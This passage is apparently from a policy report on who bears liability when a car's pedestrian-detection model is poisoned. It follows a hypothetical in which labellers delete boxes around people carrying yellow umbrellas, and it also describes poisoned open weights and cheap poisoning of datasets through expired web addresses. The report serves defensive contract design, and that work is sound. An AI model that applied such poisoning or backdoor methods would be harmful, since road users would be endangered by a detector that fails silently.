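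The US also has a supply-chain rule for connected vehicles, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It bans certain software from companies with close ties to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The rule covers software for a vehicle's external connections and for automated driving systems that can perform the whole driving task, a category that does not include emergency brakes that assist a human driver.

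Even for a self-driving car, the rule probably does not cover data labelling, because it concerns software that runs on the vehicle's main processors and labels do not run there. The Commerce Department could argue that a Chinese labelling company helped develop the driving software, but the rule does not list labelling as a form of development. The rule is also a poor safeguard against poisoning in general, because it depends on who owns or controls a supplier and so would not affect a dishonest employee at an American labelling company.

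### A collision traced to a subcontractor's employee

Suppose the annotation contractor in the braking example subcontracts some of its work to a smaller labelling firm. One of that firm's employees reviews finished frames and can edit all of them. The employee deletes the boxes around people with yellow umbrellas, and the software company trains the model on the edited frames. The carmaker first supplies the car in 2027, in an EU country that has adopted the directive. In 2029 the car hits a pedestrian with a yellow umbrella, causing losses of €800,000.

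The pedestrian may never need to sue the carmaker, because cars in the EU must have liability insurance and the insurer will often pay first. If national law transfers the pedestrian's rights to the insurer, the insurer can bring the claim under the directive.

At that point, nobody knows about the altered labels. The claimant has a recording of a car that did not slow down for a person in plain view, and argues that this was an obvious malfunction. The carmaker replies that its system sometimes misses people. The court orders the carmaker to disclose its test results and field reports, which include two near misses, both involving yellow umbrellas. The carmaker asks the Tier 1 for an explanation, and the software company finds the missing boxes. The labels match the contractor's signed delivery, and the edit history points to one account at the smaller firm.

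This discovery largely establishes the carmaker's liability because it shows that the car was defective when it went on sale. The employee's crime does not reduce that liability.

| Who | Liable to the pedestrian under the directive? | Other possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | Yes | Recall, questions from the approval authority |
| Tier 1 | Yes, for the braking system | Claim from the carmaker |
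| Software company | Yes, for the model | Claims from the Tier 1 and the carmaker |
| Annotation contractor | Probably not | Contract claim from the software company |
| Smaller labelling firm | Probably not | Contract claim from the contractor, possibly liability for its employee |
| Employee | No | Prosecution, personal liability under national law |

The directive leaves other national claims intact, so the pedestrian could also sue the employee for deliberate harm. Whether the employer is also liable depends on national law, particularly on how closely the deletions were connected with the employee's job. The employee and the employer may both have less than €800,000. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made such fault-based claims easier to prove.

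Separately from compensation, the approval authority would want to know whether the carmaker had considered tampering at its data suppliers, what its agreement with the Tier 1 required, and how quickly it dealt with the other cars. A CIA that covered training data would help the carmaker. But if nobody had checked whether the Tier 1 passed the requirement on, the authority could still find that the carmaker had not managed the risk. It could then require the carmaker to fix the problem, or withdraw its certificate.

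If the carmaker pays the €800,000, the directive lets it seek the money under national law from the other liable companies, the Tier 1 and the software company. If the Tier 1 pays, it can seek the money from the software company in the same way, subject to any liability cap in their contract.

A manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product cannot recover from that company if the company was a small or micro enterprise when it first sold the software and the manufacturer had waived the right by contract. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets, counting linked companies. If the Tier 1 had signed such a waiver, it would have to bear the loss itself, but the pedestrian's rights would not change. It is less clear whether the carmaker, which signed nothing with the software company, could still claim from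 it directly.

Without a waiver, the software company could have to pay the €800,000. The contractor is probably not liable under the directive, so to recover the money from the contractor, the software company would have to show that the contractor broke their contract or was at fault under national law. In the earlier example of three successive agreements, the contractor promised only to keep the footage confidential, and it kept that promise. The software company may therefore have to bear the cost of labels that somebody else altered.

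## What do commercial contracts leave unassigned?

The confidentiality contract that protected the annotation contractor was hypothetical, but several companies that supply data, labels and models publish their standard terms, which apply to customers who sign up without negotiating.

Six of these documents cover the kinds of supplier that the software company depends on. Two are licences for driving datasets, one from the robotaxi company Waymo (2025) and one for NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, which customers may use to develop commercial driving systems. Sama's *Master Service Agreement* and Scale AI's *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024) are the terms of two American image-labelling companies. Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) covers a general vision model with downloadable weights, and NVIDIA (2026) sets the terms for the chipmaker's paid AI software.

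| Terms | Warranty | Security promised by the supplier | Subcontractors | Most the supplier would pay | Who covers claims by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA dataset licence | None | None | Not mentioned | Nothing | Customer, if it breaks the licence |
| Waymo dataset licence | None | None | Not mentioned | Nothing | Customer |
| Sama | Professional work, with 30 days to complain | A programme to protect the customer's data | Sama answers for them | 12 months' fees | Sama, for infringement and injuries it wrongfully causes |
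| Scale AI | None | A programme to protect the customer's materials | Remote contractors may do the labelling | Six months' fees | Scale AI for infringement, customer for its use of the labels |
| Meta model licence | None | None | Not mentioned | Nothing | Customer |
| NVIDIA software licence | No known malware that makes the product unusable, and 30 days of matching its documentation | None beyond the malware warranty | NVIDIA answers for them | 12 months' fees, or $100 for free software | NVIDIA for infringement, customer for its own products |

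None of the six mentions poisoned data, altered labels or backdoored weights. The malware warranty comes closest.

Suppliers wrote these terms to protect themselves, and a customer with a large order can often get better ones. At Sama, a project's statement of work overrides the general terms, and at Scale AI a separately signed agreement replaces them. The published terms are therefore what a customer gets if it doesn't ask for more, as a small software company with a modest labelling budget probably doesn't.

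There is little systematic evidence about AI contracts in general. Blake (2026), in *AI Vendor Contracts Claim Broad Data Rights in 92%*, reports a March 2025 study by the contract-analysis company TermScout, which found that 92% of AI vendors' contracts claimed more rights over customers' data than the service required. Blake adds that many contracts cap the vendor's liability, but gives no percentage. Broad data rights have some bearing on poisoning, because if a vendor trains its own labelling model on customers' material, one malicious customer could affect the labels of all the others.

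### Labelling terms that protect the pictures

Sama and Scale AI both promise a security programme that protects the integrity of what the customer sends them, which for the software company is the footage. Neither extends that promise to the finished labels, which Sama calls "Deliverables" and Scale AI calls "Output". The intruder in the umbrella example changes only the labels, so the integrity promise does not cover the change.

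The difference would matter in a dispute, because the software company would have to argue that the labels count as its own data, perhaps because it had sent some of them back for correction. Day to day, it may not matter, since the login that protects the pictures probably protects the labels too.

Sama's duty to report a break-in is similarly narrow. It must promptly tell the customer about any unauthorised disclosure of the customer's data, but this doesn't cover an intruder who deletes bounding boxes without copying anything. A separate clause requires Sama to report events that may affect its ability to meet the project's requirements. Under that clause, Sama would have to report deleted boxes it knew about, but it might not have to report a strange login with no visible effect.

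The deadline for reporting poor work is a bigger problem. Unless the statement of work says otherwise, the customer accepts the labels by receiving them. The customer then has 30 days to report poor work, and Sama's only obligation is to redo the labels or, failing that, refund the fee. The software company in the example found the missing boxes years later, after a collision.

Sama's promise to cover injury claims is the most useful term in any of the six documents. If a pedestrian sued the software company and Sama's wrongful conduct had caused the injury, Sama would pay. But the promise is subject to Sama's overall cap, which limits its liability to the fees paid in the 12 months before the claim. If the labelling finished in 2026 and the claim arrived in 2029, the software company would have paid nothing in those 12 months, so on a literal reading the cap would be zero, though a court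 might reject that reading. Scale AI's cap counts back from the event that caused the liability, so the fees from the time of the tampering would count.

Scale AI's terms also forbid customers to use the labels in activities where an inaccurate label could lead to serious injury or death, which on any ordinary reading includes automatic braking. Carmakers and their suppliers presumably sign separate agreements that lift this ban. A small company that accepted the standard terms would be in breach as soon as it put a model trained on the labels into a braking system. The six-month cap would not protect the company, because it limits only Scale AI's liability.

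### Datasets that the customer must destroy

The NVIDIA dataset licence expires 12 months after the download, and the customer must then destroy every copy. If the software company had trained its model on this dataset in 2026, it would have had no footage left to examine after the 2029 collision. It could download the dataset again under a new licence, but NVIDIA may have updated the files by then. A hash recorded in 2026 would show whether the new files matched the originals.

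The licence also ends automatically if the customer takes part in legal proceedings against NVIDIA over the dataset. A company that sued NVIDIA over poisoned labels would therefore have to destroy its own evidence. A court would expect the company to preserve it and might well refuse to enforce the clause, but a cautious company would want legal advice before deleting anything.

Confidentiality could keep a warning from reaching the Tier 1. NVIDIA's licence treats the dataset, its features and any performance results as confidential, and the customer may share them only with its authorised users. If the software company noticed something odd in the labels, it could tell NVIDIA, but telling the Tier 1 might breach the licence. NVIDIA asks customers to use its security vulnerability page to report faces or number plates that it failed to anonymise. It doesn't ask them to report suspicious labels,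 although they could use the same page.

Software produced the labels in this case, so no annotation contractor was involved. NVIDIA's page for the full dataset (1,727 hours of driving in 25 countries) describes the labels as machine-generated, not as verified ground truth. A customer that wants to know who could have altered the labels would have to ask about NVIDIA's labelling models.

The software company couldn't use the Waymo dataset, because the licence bars any model trained on it from operating a vehicle or helping to operate one. The open project might have trained on it, but anyone who publishes such a model must pass on Waymo's terms and name the dataset. A later user who puts the model to commercial use loses their rights and must delete it.

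Waymo's general website terms also apply, and they do not limit Waymo's liability for gross negligence, fraud or intentional misconduct (Waymo, 2018). The dataset licence rules out damages of every kind without repeating these exceptions, and it takes priority where the two conflict. It is therefore unclear whether a user could recover anything even if a Waymo employee had deliberately poisoned the data.

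### Weights and paid software

Under Meta's licence, the user alone decides whether the model is suitable and accepts all the risks. Meta excludes liability for direct and indirect losses, and the user must protect Meta against third-party claims. A software company that used the model would therefore be promising to cover Meta if a pedestrian sued Meta over a backdoor that was already in the weights.

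The licence also forbids users to reverse engineer the model or "discover the underlying components". A program that reconstructs triggers is used to find what is hidden inside a model, so a careful lawyer might ask Meta for permission before anyone runs one. The ban was probably not aimed at security testing, though, and Meta publishes the weights for anyone to inspect.

Under Meta's conditions, a company that passes on the model, or a version it has trained further, must include the licence and display the words "Built with DINOv3". The Tier 1 would then learn which family of weights the braking system started from, though not the exact file.

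Paid software comes with slightly more protection. NVIDIA warrants that, to its knowledge, its paid products contain no malicious code at the time of delivery. Its examples of malicious code include "trap doors" and "Trojan horses", which could describe a backdoor, but the warranty covers only code that would make the product unusable. A backdoored pedestrian detector remains usable, as the attacker needs it to be. NVIDIA would also not be in breach if it did not know about the backdoor. If it did breach the warranty, it would owe a repair, a replacement or a refund of unused fees.

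The click-through licence for NVIDIA's DRIVE driving software lets customers use it in test vehicles. NVIDIA has not tested or certified the software for critical applications, and makes the customer solely responsible for adding enough safety and redundancy. It makes an exception for customers with an explicit warranty of compliance with automotive safety standards. Carmakers that put such software into production presumably negotiate for that warranty, but it would confirm compliance with standards such as ISO 26262, which do not mention poisoning.

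### Strong terms about secrecy

These companies can write demanding terms when they want to. Waymo's ban on commercial use still applies to a model no matter how many later owners it has. Scale AI requires everyone who sees confidential information to sign an agreement at least as strict as its own. NVIDIA can audit its software customers every year and requires them to keep records for three years after the agreement ends. NVIDIA's own liability for leaking a customer's secrets has no cap.

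Similar terms could protect the integrity of labels and weights, but in these documents they protect secrets, copyright and licence fees. Most also put the burden on the customer. The software company must let NVIDIA check how it uses the software, but has no right to check how NVIDIA trained a model.

Bargaining power may be part of the explanation, since Hopkins and colleagues note that a handful of well-resourced organisations dominate the most advanced models. Habit is probably another part, because lawyers have decades of experience with leaks and infringement, but few have seen a case of poisoning.

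### Six duties without an owner

Some gaps are visible in the contract terms. Others depend on what the companies do in practice, or on contracts that no outsider has seen.

| Duty | Gap shown by the published terms | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Checking subcontracted labellers | No promise to vet them or limit what they can edit | That the annotation companies do not do this anyway |
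| Vouching for open weights | Meta gives no warranty and leaves suitability to the user | That no user checks them thoroughly |
| Looking for backdoors after acceptance | No duty to search, and complaint periods of 30 days | That the customer does not search either |
| Keeping data for an investigation | NVIDIA's footage must go after 12 months, and the labelling terms do not require an edit history | That the companies actually delete their histories |
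| Paying for retraining and recall | Caps, and exclusions for indirect losses | Which company further up the chain pays instead |
| Bearing the loss when nobody can find the source | No rule for dividing such a loss | That the loss stays where it first falls |

#### Labellers, weights and later searches

Sama accepts liability for its subcontractors' mistakes and misconduct as if they were its own. The software company can therefore claim against Sama, but the clause does not require anyone to check who the subcontracted workers are. Sama also warrants that its workers have the necessary skills and experience, but a skilled saboteur would also meet that requirement.

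Each company can pass on open weights without promising anything about them. The open project disclaims all responsibility for them, and the software company may then warrant only its own training work. The Tier 1 could reasonably assume that somebody had examined the weights, even if the only check anyone made was that the download was complete.

Searching a model for backdoors after acceptance is useful because detection methods improve. A scanner released in 2028 might find a backdoor in a model that passed every test in 2026. By then the annotation contractor has been paid, the complaint period is over, and the engineers who trained the model are working on its successor. The cybersecurity interface agreement requires the Tier 1 to monitor for new vulnerabilities, but the Tier 1 can meet that requirement by reading vulnerability announcements, without running a new scanner on an old model.

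#### Retraining, recall and unexplained losses

Suppose relabelling the frames costs $50,000, training and testing a new model costs $1 million, and the carmaker has to repair 200,000 cars. If each repair needs a $100 workshop visit, the recall costs $20 million. An over-the-air update would be far cheaper.

Sama would normally bear only one of these costs, the relabelling, and only if the customer complained in time. Lawyers could argue over whether retraining is a direct loss, which Sama's terms cover up to the cap, or an indirect one, which they exclude. Scale AI's terms leave less room for argument because they exclude both direct and indirect losses from inaccurate data.

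Companies further up the supply chain pay the remaining costs. Carmakers usually write their own purchasing terms, which often make the Tier 1 supplier pay for recalls that its parts cause. The Tier 1 will try to impose similar terms on the software company. At the bottom of the chain, however, sellers write the contracts, so the software company makes broad promises to its customer but receives only narrow ones from its own suppliers.

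The companies might never find the source. Hopkins and colleagues point out that different inputs to an AI system can produce the same output, so an outcome may not be traceable to a single cause. A camera that misses people with umbrellas might have learned this from the contractor's labels, from the open weights, or from an accidental shortage of umbrellas in the footage. To recover money from the contractor, the software company would have to prove that the contractor was at fault. If the evidence fits all three explanations equally well, the software company will fail to prove this and will bear the loss.

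Hilbert suggests dividing liability among many contributors by borrowing from the rules on environmental damage, vaccines and finance. The American vaccine programme, for example, compensates people from a fund financed by a tax on each dose, and they don't have to prove that a manufacturer was at fault. Suppliers of training data could pay into a similar fund, but it would spread the cost of poisoning without giving any one supplier much reason to prevent it.

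### Why a warranty alone may change little

One remedy is to require the annotation contractor to warrant that nobody has tampered with its labels. Whether this would change the contractor's behaviour depends on how much it could lose by breaching the warranty.

Suppose a control, such as having a second worker approve every deleted box, costs the contractor $100,000 and cuts the chance of a planted backdoor from 1% to 0.2%. If a backdoor would cause $200 million of harm, the control saves society an expected $1.6 million (0.8% × $200 million), which is 16 times what the contractor spends.

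The contractor's calculation is different. Suppose investigators would trace a backdoor to the contractor one time in ten, and its liability is capped at $2 million. The control then saves the contractor 0.8% × 10% × $2 million, or $1,600. If the customer negotiates the cap away but the contractor has only $20 million in assets, the control saves it $16,000. A contractor that cared only about its liability would not spend $100,000 on the control in either case.

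These figures are invented, but they are already based on the best possible warranty, under which the contractor pays whenever someone traces the backdoor to it. Varying the figures shows what would have to change.

| Most the contractor can pay | Chance of tracing the backdoor | Expected saving to the contractor | Worth $100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million (cap) | 10% | $1,600 | No |
| $2 million (cap) | 100% | $16,000 | No |
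| $20 million (all its assets) | 10% | $16,000 | No |
| $20 million (all its assets) | 100% | $160,000 | Yes |
| $200 million (the full harm) | 10% | $160,000 | Yes |

With the cap in place, the control would not pay for itself even if tracing were perfect, but without the cap it would once the chance of tracing reached 62.5%. Signed deliveries and edit histories would raise that chance, so a customer that negotiates for a higher cap should also negotiate for these records.

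The result also depends on the control's cost. If the labelling tool can already log every deletion, turning that on might cost a few hundred dollars, and liability capped at $2 million would be reason enough to do it. Weak liability mainly discourages expensive controls, such as duplicate labelling.

#### Shavell and Holmström

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. A company with $20 million loses no more to a $200 million judgment than to a $20 million one, so it takes too little care. It also has too little reason to buy liability insurance, because part of each premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave to the victims. A liability cap has a similar effect on care, except that the customer has agreed to the cap.

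Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) deals with work that several people produce together when nobody can observe how much each contributed. If they simply divide the result among themselves, each gets only part of the benefit of working harder, and all of them do too little. The same reasoning applies to dividing a loss. Suppose the dataset vendor, the contractor, the open project and the software company agreed to share the cost of any backdoor equally, and could all afford to. A control that prevents $1.6 million of expected harm would save whichever of them paid for it only $400,000. That party would still buy the $100,000 control, but it would turn down one that cost $500,000, even though the four together would gain $1.1 million.

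Holmström's solution is to let the penalties add up to more than the loss, with an outsider collecting the difference. If each of the four companies had to pay the full cost of any backdoor, each would have the right incentive. This is hard to imagine in a car supply chain, because a small labelling firm couldn't pay, and few companies would sign a contract that made them pay in full for what another company's employee did.

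The companies could also bargain. Whoever expects to bear most of the $200 million would gain by paying the contractor the $100,000 and asking it directly for the control. The carmaker is the most likely to do this, because injured people can claim from it no matter what its contracts say. But it would have to know that the contractor exists and be able to confirm that the second worker is really checking the deletions.

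### Reputation, insurance and audits

Suppliers have a reason to protect their reputation as well as limit their liability. An annotation company that became known for a poisoned braking system could lose its other car customers, and no liability cap limits that loss. Those customers may leave on suspicion alone, without the proof that a court would require.

Reputation alone would justify the $100,000 control only if the contractor expected a backdoor to cost it at least $12.5 million in future profit. If customers suspected the right company only half the time, the threshold would be $25 million. A large annotation company that serves several carmakers might have that much to lose, but a small subcontractor does not, and it could close and start again under another name. Fear for its reputation could also lead a contractor not to report a strange login that the carmaker needs to know about.

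Insurance could provide money that the contractor lacks, and insurers could charge lower premiums to companies that use good controls. If the contractor had $200 million of cover, the control would save the insurer $160,000 a year in expected claims, assuming that the 1% risk is annual and that investigators trace one backdoor in ten. The insurer could therefore afford a discount that covers the cost of the control.

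A contractor whose liability is capped at $2 million has little reason to buy more insurance than that. Insurers also have almost no claims from which to estimate the risk, since no case of a poisoned model in a production car is publicly known. Many cyber policies exclude bodily injury, and many general liability policies exclude losses from cyberattacks, so an injury caused by a poisoned model could fall outside both. If the carmaker's or Tier 1's insurer pays first, it can usually take over its customer's claims against suppliers, but the same liability caps will limit what it recovers.

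Audits give a stronger incentive because they do not depend on anyone finding a backdoor. Suppose the software company audits the contractor once during the contract, has a 50% chance of noticing that nobody checks the deletions, and would then cancel work that earns the contractor $400,000 in profit. Skipping the control would cost the contractor an expected $200,000, twice the price of the control.

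An audit works only if it reaches the company that has the information. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reports that New York City requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias every year but puts no duties on the vendors, which can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Only 5% of employers posted the required reports. The vendors' refusals explain only part of that figure, because employers had their own reasons not to comply.

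The braking example has the same weakness. The Tier 1 can send an auditor to the software company under the safety standard, but the software company could not insist on seeing who had deleted a box. Sama's published terms commit it only to answering questions and meeting to review the work, and Scale AI's offer no inspection at all.

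## What would an agreement that covers poisoning say?

Edit histories, inspections and signed deliveries help against poisoning, but a supplier has to provide them only if its contract requires them. The draft matrix below sets out these duties for the braking system. It is an invented example, and its time limits and percentages are only starting points for negotiation. A carmaker could add its ten rows to a cybersecurity interface agreement (CIA) in the style of the VDA template.

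### A draft responsibility matrix

| Activity | Responsible | Accountable | Evidence handed over | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis of the training pipeline | Software company | Tier 1 | List of who can change recordings, labels and weights, and what each change could do to the brakes | Before any footage goes out for labelling, then yearly |
| Vetting of labellers | Annotation contractor | Software company | Names of subcontracted firms, number of people who can edit, confirmation of identity checks | Before anyone gets an account |
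| Control of data changes | Dataset vendor (recordings), annotation contractor (labels) | Software company | Signed deliveries, edit history, comparison with a second set of labels for 5% of frames | History daily, the rest with each delivery |
| Approval of pretrained weights | Software company | Tier 1 | Exact file, its source, what the project discloses about its data, test results | Before further training |
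| Independent inspection | Outside laboratory | Tier 1 | Whether each control works, reported to the Tier 1 and the carmaker | Before the first release, then yearly and after major changes |
| Backdoor testing | Software company (weights), Tier 1 (behaviour) | Carmaker | Methods, objects tried as triggers, share of pedestrians missed with each | Before each release, then yearly |
| Record retention | Every company, for its own records | Carmaker | Receipt from an independent custodian, with a hash of each file | Deposit within 30 days, keep until 12 years after the last car sale |
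| Notification of a suspected compromise | Whichever company suspects it | Carmaker | Accounts, dates and files involved | 24 hours for the warning, five days for details |
| Retraining and field action | Software company (model), Tier 1 (system), carmaker (cars) | Carmaker | Corrected data, new signed model, results of tests with the trigger | Temporary measure within 7 days, new model within 90 |
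| Cost | Company that broke its duty, up to its cap | Carmaker | Bills and the deposited records | Carmaker pays at once, the companies settle within a year |

The software company would analyse the threats, because it knows how labels reach the training run. The VDA template gives this task to the carmaker. The analysis may reveal work that nobody has priced, so the agreement should let the software company revise its quotation once afterwards.

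The software company is also accountable for the labellers and for data changes, because only it has a contract with the annotation contractor. It hires a second annotation company to label a random 5% of the frames. Heyn and colleagues' interviewees agreed that labelling costs rise in proportion to the number of frames but exponentially with quality. Labelling 5% of the frames a second time should therefore add about 5% to the bill, whereas improving all the labels would cost far more.

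The Tier 1 approves the pretrained weights and should ask how the open project collected its pictures. Some large public image collections are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can replace the picture there. According to the NSA guide, poisoning such a collection costs roughly $1,000 in many instances, and as little as $60 for one collection. A project that recorded a hash of each picture when it made the list could detect the replacements.

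The carmaker approves the backdoor tests because the Tier 1 loses money when a failed test delays delivery. The tests are repeated every year on models already in cars so that newer scanners can find what earlier tests missed.

The records must be kept for ten years after the last sale because of the EU directive's time limit on compensation, and the draft adds two years for lawsuits that begin just before the deadline. The EU's code for general-purpose AI also sets a ten-year minimum for detailed safety records, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The carmaker deposits records too. Exponent recommends keeping the model version and the sensor frames from around each incident. Storage adds little to the expense, since a million frames of 5 megabytes each fit on one large hard drive. Protecting pictures of people's faces for that long is harder, and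 the companies would need a justification under privacy law for keeping them.

A company that suspects tampering warns its customer and the carmaker at the same time. If a warning from a subcontracted labelling firm had to pass through the contractor, the software company and the Tier 1, with 24 hours allowed at each step, it could take four days to reach the carmaker.

Switching off automatic braking would usually be a bad temporary measure, because a system that misses only people with yellow umbrellas still protects everyone else. The carmaker could instead let the car brake when either the camera or the radar detects a pedestrian, and accept some unnecessary braking.

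#### Dividing the cost

A company breaches its duty if it neglects the tasks in its row, or if one of its own workers or subcontractors does the tampering. A company that can't produce the records it should have deposited is also treated as the source and is liable up to its cap. Without that rule, deleting the edit history would be the easiest defence.

If investigators cannot find the source, the carmaker bears 50% of the loss, the Tier 1 30% and the software company 20%. The same shares apply to any amount above a company's cap. For the $21 million retraining and recall bill in the earlier example, the carmaker would pay $10.5 million, the Tier 1 $6.3 million and the software company $4.2 million. The percentages are arbitrary, but agreeing on them in advance keeps the whole loss from staying with whichever company pays first.

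The annotation contractor bears no share of an unexplained loss. Any share it could afford would be too small to persuade it to buy an expensive control, so the software company pays for the controls directly, as a separate item in the price.

### Wording for four clauses

The matrix needs a few sentences of contract language to work beyond the two companies that sign it.

| Clause | Draft wording |
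|---|---|
| Flow-down | The supplier will put this matrix and these four clauses, unchanged, into its contract with every company that can alter recordings, labels or weights. It will send the customer a copy without prices before that company gets access. |
| Inspection | Once a year, and after any major change to the data or the model, an inspector acceptable to both companies may visit the supplier, read the edit history and try to change a label without approval. The inspector reports whether each control works and keeps everything else confidential. |
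| Retention | Within 30 days of each delivery, the supplier will deposit the files, their signatures and the edit history with an independent custodian. The custodian will release them to an investigator if the carmaker reports a suspected compromise, even if the supplier no longer exists. |
| Notification | A company that suspects that someone without permission could have changed recordings, labels or weights will warn its customer and the carmaker within 24 hours, whether or not it has found a change. |

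"Unchanged" is the most important word in the flow-down clause because it stops requirements from shrinking at each level, as happened in the earlier example of three successive agreements. Each company still signs only with its direct customer and suppliers, but they all sign the same matrix.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines the same choice for Article 25 of the AI Act. The company that sells the final system could sign an agreement with every supplier, or each company could sign with its own suppliers and pass the information along. Schnurr prefers the second option because the final company often can't identify all the others. But the Act mostly doesn't specify what a supplier must demand from its own suppliers, and Schnurr leaves this to future guidance. Copying the matrix word for word is a crude way to fill this gap, but a customer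 can check it by comparing two documents.

The carmaker has no contract with the annotation contractor, so the retention and notification clauses should also say that the carmaker can enforce them. Many legal systems let two companies give a third this right.

### Model clauses and official guidance

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are the closest thing to a ready-made contract. They are for public bodies that buy AI systems, but they are rapidly becoming a reference for private contracts too, according to *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

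The Commission's definition of the buyer's data is useful against poisoning because it includes versions that a supplier has labelled or cleaned. The labelling companies' standard terms do not protect the labels in this way. If the software company adopted this definition, the labels on its footage would be its data from the moment a worker drew them.

The clauses also let the buyer audit the supplier once a calendar year and after any substantial modification, and send an independent auditor. Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* likewise recommend an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. Under the clauses, the buyer pays the auditor and the supplier's reasonable costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a breach. The draft inspection row could use the same rule. The clauses also let the buyer publish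 the conclusions, which would be unwise for a braking system because a published weakness helps attackers.

The Commission's clauses mention data and model poisoning only in an annex on security measures that the parties fill in, as examples of what they may need to address. The clauses do not require the supplier to impose the same terms on its own suppliers. The supplier covers third-party claims over intellectual property and data protection, but not over injuries. It keeps the system's logs until the contract ends and then hands them to the buyer, but these logs record the system's operation, not who edited the labels.

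In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells objects that the clauses contain no substantive requirements. That criticism is fair for poisoning, since the parties have to write the relevant measures themselves, but too harsh for the audit rules, which a buyer could use as they stand. The lack of general liability terms is deliberate, because the clauses are attached to a contract that already settles liability.

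#### Duties by role

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, assigns duties to developers, system operators and data custodians. The software company would be a developer. The Tier 1 and the carmaker would be system operators, because they build the model into a product and maintain it. A data custodian is anyone who controls the permissions for data and its integrity, which describes the annotation contractor well. The contractor would have to keep an inventory of its data, control versions and prevent unauthorised access, whether or not labels count as a vehicle component.

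Under the standard, developers and system operators should analyse the threat of data poisoning. They must assess outside providers before working with them and rerun evaluations on any released model they plan to use. Developers must publish hashes of their model's components and record where public training data came from. Some of the most useful measures, including using independent security testers and being able to restore a known good state, are only recommended.

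The ETSI standard sets no deadlines and does not divide costs or liability. It also requires a developer that retires a model to securely delete the applicable data, which conflicts with the draft's retention clause. A software company that replaced its pedestrian model in 2028 could destroy the evidence about cars still on the road. An agreement that cites the standard should state that the retention clause takes priority.

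#### Advice from security agencies

The NSA guide advises data users to consider demanding that dataset and model providers formally certify that their systems are free from known compromised data. The word "known" seriously limits this certification, because a dataset vendor that has never looked for tampering can truthfully sign it. The guide's rules for changes are stricter. Whoever revises data signs the revision, and the database records every change without overwriting earlier entries. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer stops the training and audits the whole database. The draft could include that last rule, which the software company can apply without the contractor's help.

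The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries. The guidance recommends that organisations put security requirements and a division of responsibility into their contracts, but provides no wording. It also recommends testing outside data on isolated computers before use and keeping a register of approved model versions. Under the guidance, direct suppliers and their suppliers should report incidents "upon discovery". The draft clause refers to suspicion because a contractor that had noticed only a strange login could reasonably think it had not yet discovered an incident.

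The *Software Acquisition Guide*, a questionnaire for government buyers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is better at finding hidden subcontractors. It asks whether contractors may subcontract their work, whether sub-suppliers must report security incidents, how long the supplier keeps its archives, and whether the licence lets the customer or a trusted third party scan the software. A Tier 1 could ask the software company all these questions before signing. But the guide's questions about AI in the supply chain concern AI-written code and AI tools for programmers, so a supplier could answer them without mentioning its training labels.

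The security agencies' guides and the ETSI standard set no fixed deadlines, and the Commission's clauses say only that the supplier must correct a fault "immediately". Car industry documents cover deadlines more. AVCDL provides guidance on service level agreements, which set response times, alongside its CIA template, and Exponent recommends including response times for vulnerabilities in the CIA itself.

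### Three cases

#### A bribed labeller

Suppose someone pays a reviewer at the subcontracted labelling firm to delete the boxes around people with yellow umbrellas. The reviewer has worked there for years and has no criminal record, so vetting would not flag them.

The row on data changes determines the outcome in this case, and the flow-down clause binds the firm to it. A colleague has to approve each deletion, and the software company receives the edit history the next day. If the company looks at the pictures, it will see that the deleted boxes all contained umbrellas.

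A bribed worker could also never draw the boxes, which leaves no deletion in the history. The second set of labels covers this. If the attack needed about 1,065 altered images, as in the umbrella experiment, a random 5% of the frames would contain about 53 of them. In each, one company would have marked a pedestrian that the other had not. The software company still has to examine what these disagreements have in common, or it will mistake them for carelessness.

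The contractor pays for the damage up to its liability cap, because a subcontractor's worker did the tampering. The draft agreement fails if the contractor secretly uses another firm. Nobody at that firm has signed anything, and its workers may share the contractor's accounts, in which case the edit history would attribute their changes to the wrong person.

#### Open weights that turn out to be compromised

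Suppose the braking system goes on sale in 2027, and in 2028 researchers announce that someone poisoned the pictures used to train the open project's weights. The row on pretrained weights identifies the exact file, so the software company can tell the same day which of its models started from that file, and the carmaker can work out which cars have those models.

The open project has not signed any agreement and has no duty to warn anyone. The row should therefore require the software company to follow the project's announcements for as long as the cars are in use. Otherwise the notification clause has no effect, because it applies only once one of the companies suspects something.

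The 90-day limit for a new model is the term most likely to be missed. The carmaker cannot go back to an earlier version, as it could after an ordinary software fault, because the earlier version started from the same weights. The software company has to find other weights, train again and repeat its tests, and then the Tier 1 and the carmaker have to repeat theirs. A spare model from a different source would save time, but somebody would have to pay to develop it.

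The companies also cannot easily tell whether further training had already removed the backdoor. The Tier 1 can test for the backdoor if the researchers publish the trigger. Otherwise, the carmaker must decide on a recall without knowing whether its cars are affected.

The software company chose the weights and the Tier 1 approved them, but neither broke a duty if both followed the row, so the parties split the loss according to the fixed shares. This is harsh on the carmaker, which had no say in the choice and might reasonably demand a right to approve the weights as well.

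#### A backdoor from a vendor that no longer exists

Suppose production starts in 2027, the dataset vendor goes out of business in 2029, and in 2030 the carmaker notices that its cars keep missing people with yellow umbrellas. This time the labels are correct. An employee of the vendor had added yellow umbrellas to pictures of empty pavements. The contractor drew no boxes there because there were no people to mark, and the model learned to treat a yellow umbrella as a sign that nobody was present.

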